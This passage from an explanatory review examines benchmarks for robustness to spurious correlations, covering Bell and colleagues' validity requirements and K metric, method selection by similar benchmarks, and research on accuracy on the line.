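In both settings, the sign of the correlation depends on a single method. Even if we treat the 19 methods in the first row as independent, a correlation of −0.15 has a 95% interval from about −0.57 to +0.33. Correlating the methods' ranks instead of their scores gives about +0.16. The "mild" agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is just as sensitive to one method. The correlation is 0.38 with all 19 methods but 0.70 without MMD, which makes the features of different groups resemble each other and scored only 24.4% on CelebA.

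Noise explains part of the disagreement, since the worst NICO++ groups probably have about a dozen test images or fewer. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well, tied for fourth worst on NICO++ in the published scores that Bell and colleagues started from, but it came first when they reran the methods.

But noise alone doesn't explain the poor result of last-layer retraining on NICO++. With group labels, its *average* accuracy there was also low, at 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for standard training. Only classifier retraining with class weights had a lower worst-group score, but its average was 85.0%, so its low score may be due to chance on a few images. Last-layer retraining probably had too little data, because it draws equally from every group, and NICO++ has 360 groups with at most 25 validation images each. Without group labels, it balances only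 the 60 classes, which have about 145 validation images each.

Although Waterbirds and NICO++ don't reliably rank methods in opposite orders, a high score on Waterbirds is of very little use for predicting how a method will do on NICO++, which is enough to support Bell and colleagues' practical warning.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that averaging over conflicting benchmarks makes little sense if some of them don't measure the right thing. They propose three requirements:

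- **Standard training must fail on some groups.** They measure this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracies across groups.
- **The benchmark must tell methods apart.** They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike, and dissimilar ones must disagree.** This is called convergent validity, a term from research on measurement.

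The last requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task, which they call K. To calculate it, they train one model in the standard way and another with reweighting by group size. Then

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | standard model)].

Each probability is the likelihood that a model assigns to the correct labels of all test images in the worst group. Suppose this group has three images, and the models give the correct labels these probabilities:

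| | Standard model | Reweighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Image 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All three (product) | 0.018 | 0.288 |

The ratio is 16 and its natural logarithm is 2.77, or 0.92 per image. The published values must be averages per image, because a total over hundreds of images would be much larger. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, so for a typical worst-group image, the reweighted model gives the correct label nearly four times the probability that the standard model does. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it hurts.

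Unlike mutual information, K depends on how easily a network can learn the attribute and the core feature.

### Does K measure spurious correlation?

K passed several checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and it fell when they replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. It hardly depended on the learning rate or batch size, and using group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values (correlation of 0.97). But randomly changing the group labels made K worse at detecting the spurious correlation.

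They also built two datasets for which they could predict the answer. Citybirds, the copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, also had a K of 1.32. The other, Animals vs. Plants, contains photographs from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not distinguish the two continents, so there was no usable shortcut, and K was only 0.22.

CheXpert has a K of 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, even though its main problem is class imbalance, not a spurious correlation. This is probably because weighting by group size also balances the classes, which helps the worst group whether or not there is a spurious correlation. K therefore seems to measure how much balancing helps, which may be useful for choosing a method but is different from how much difficulty a spurious correlation causes.

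### Which benchmarks pass?

Bell and colleagues tested convergent validity by plotting each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the last column below shows how steeply it fell. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
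|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
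| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. They set no numerical cut-offs, and some of the differences between passing and failing are small. For example, MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNet-9 fails it with 2.2.

The conclusion about ImageNet-9 applies mainly to SubpopBench's version, in which every test image has a background from another photograph and no background label. The dataset's designers measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing two sets of altered images, which SubpopBench doesn't do. The 0.7-point spread is also puzzling, because the worst of the nine classes in Yang and colleagues' results is about seven points below the average. If the groups were the classes, the spread would have to be at least 2.6 points.

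MultiNLI's failure is even less certain. Bell and colleagues say that K values from different types of model aren't comparable, and they used BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the table, and one comparison isn't enough to fit a slope. MultiNLI's score must therefore depend on comparing its K with those of image datasets. The same problem affects CivilComments, which passed.

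Part of Waterbirds' agreement with other benchmarks comes from Citybirds, which has the same K and uses the same bird photographs. We would expect results on these two to agree even if neither dataset were a good predictor of results on others. A fairer test would pair Waterbirds with an unrelated dataset that has a similar K.

### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that performed best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. They added Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, which has 42 object classes and uses geographic regions as the groups.

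The table compares their recommendation with two simpler rules. One is to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The other is to use the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling. The figures are worst-group accuracies on the "new" dataset.

| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
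|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
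| Average | | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++. Its results averaged only 0.3 points above group DRO's and 0.5 points below resampling's. The second comparison slightly favours resampling, because most of these datasets were also used to select it.

The loss on MetaShift outweighs several small gains, but it is also weak evidence. MetaShift's scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 images, so the 7.7-point gap between resampling and the recommended method would amount to five images. Coloured MNIST was also only narrowly the closest benchmark to MetaShift, differing from it by 0.62 in K, compared with 0.65 for NICO++.

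The recommendation also requires group labels, both to train the reweighted model and to identify the worst group. Someone who has these labels can test several methods on their own validation data, which is more direct than relying on another dataset with a similar K. Calculating K takes less computing, though, because it needs only two trained models. Someone without the computing resources for a wider search could choose from the four methods that Bell and colleagues found did consistently well across benchmarks: classifier retraining, reweighting, resampling and group DRO.

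### When the ordinary test score predicts the shifted one

On many popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also have higher accuracy on the shifted test set, in a nearly linear relation called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern is a warning sign that a benchmark may not contain a harmful shift. If the shift made a shortcut harmful, models that use the shortcut more should be more accurate on ordinary data but less accurate on the shifted test set.

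A made-up example shows why the size of the shift matters. Model A uses only the bird and is right on 90% of all images. Model B also uses the background, so it is right on 97% of images where the background matches the label and on 50% of the others.

| Share of images with a matching background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
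| 5% | 90.0% | 52.4% |

A benchmark that lowered the share only to 90% would still favour model B, and researchers might conclude that standard training was robust. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that a benchmark is a reliable test if the shift reverses the misleading correlation or makes it a weak enough signal.

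This criticism mainly concerns domain generalisation, where the test data come from new sources. Waterbirds instead lowers the share of matching backgrounds to 50%, and its usual score is worst-group accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation bends the line into a moon shape under subpopulation shift. The line for agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, bends in the same way. Researchers use agreement to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. With a spurious correlation, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve, presumably because models that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so estimates based on agreement would be too optimistic.

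Ordinary and shifted accuracy can fall along a straight line even when a dataset contains a shortcut. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label. Among networks that fitted all their training data, the two accuracies were still positively correlated. The correlation became negative only when the researchers added wrong labels to the training data and the networks fitted those labels completely. A positive correlation may therefore mean only that the models differ more in general quality than in how much they use the shortcut.

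Pooling test examples can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. Such a search could find a negative correlation by chance, but they report that the images in each subset also had a recognisable theme. Worst-group accuracy can reveal such a failure only if someone has already defined the right group.
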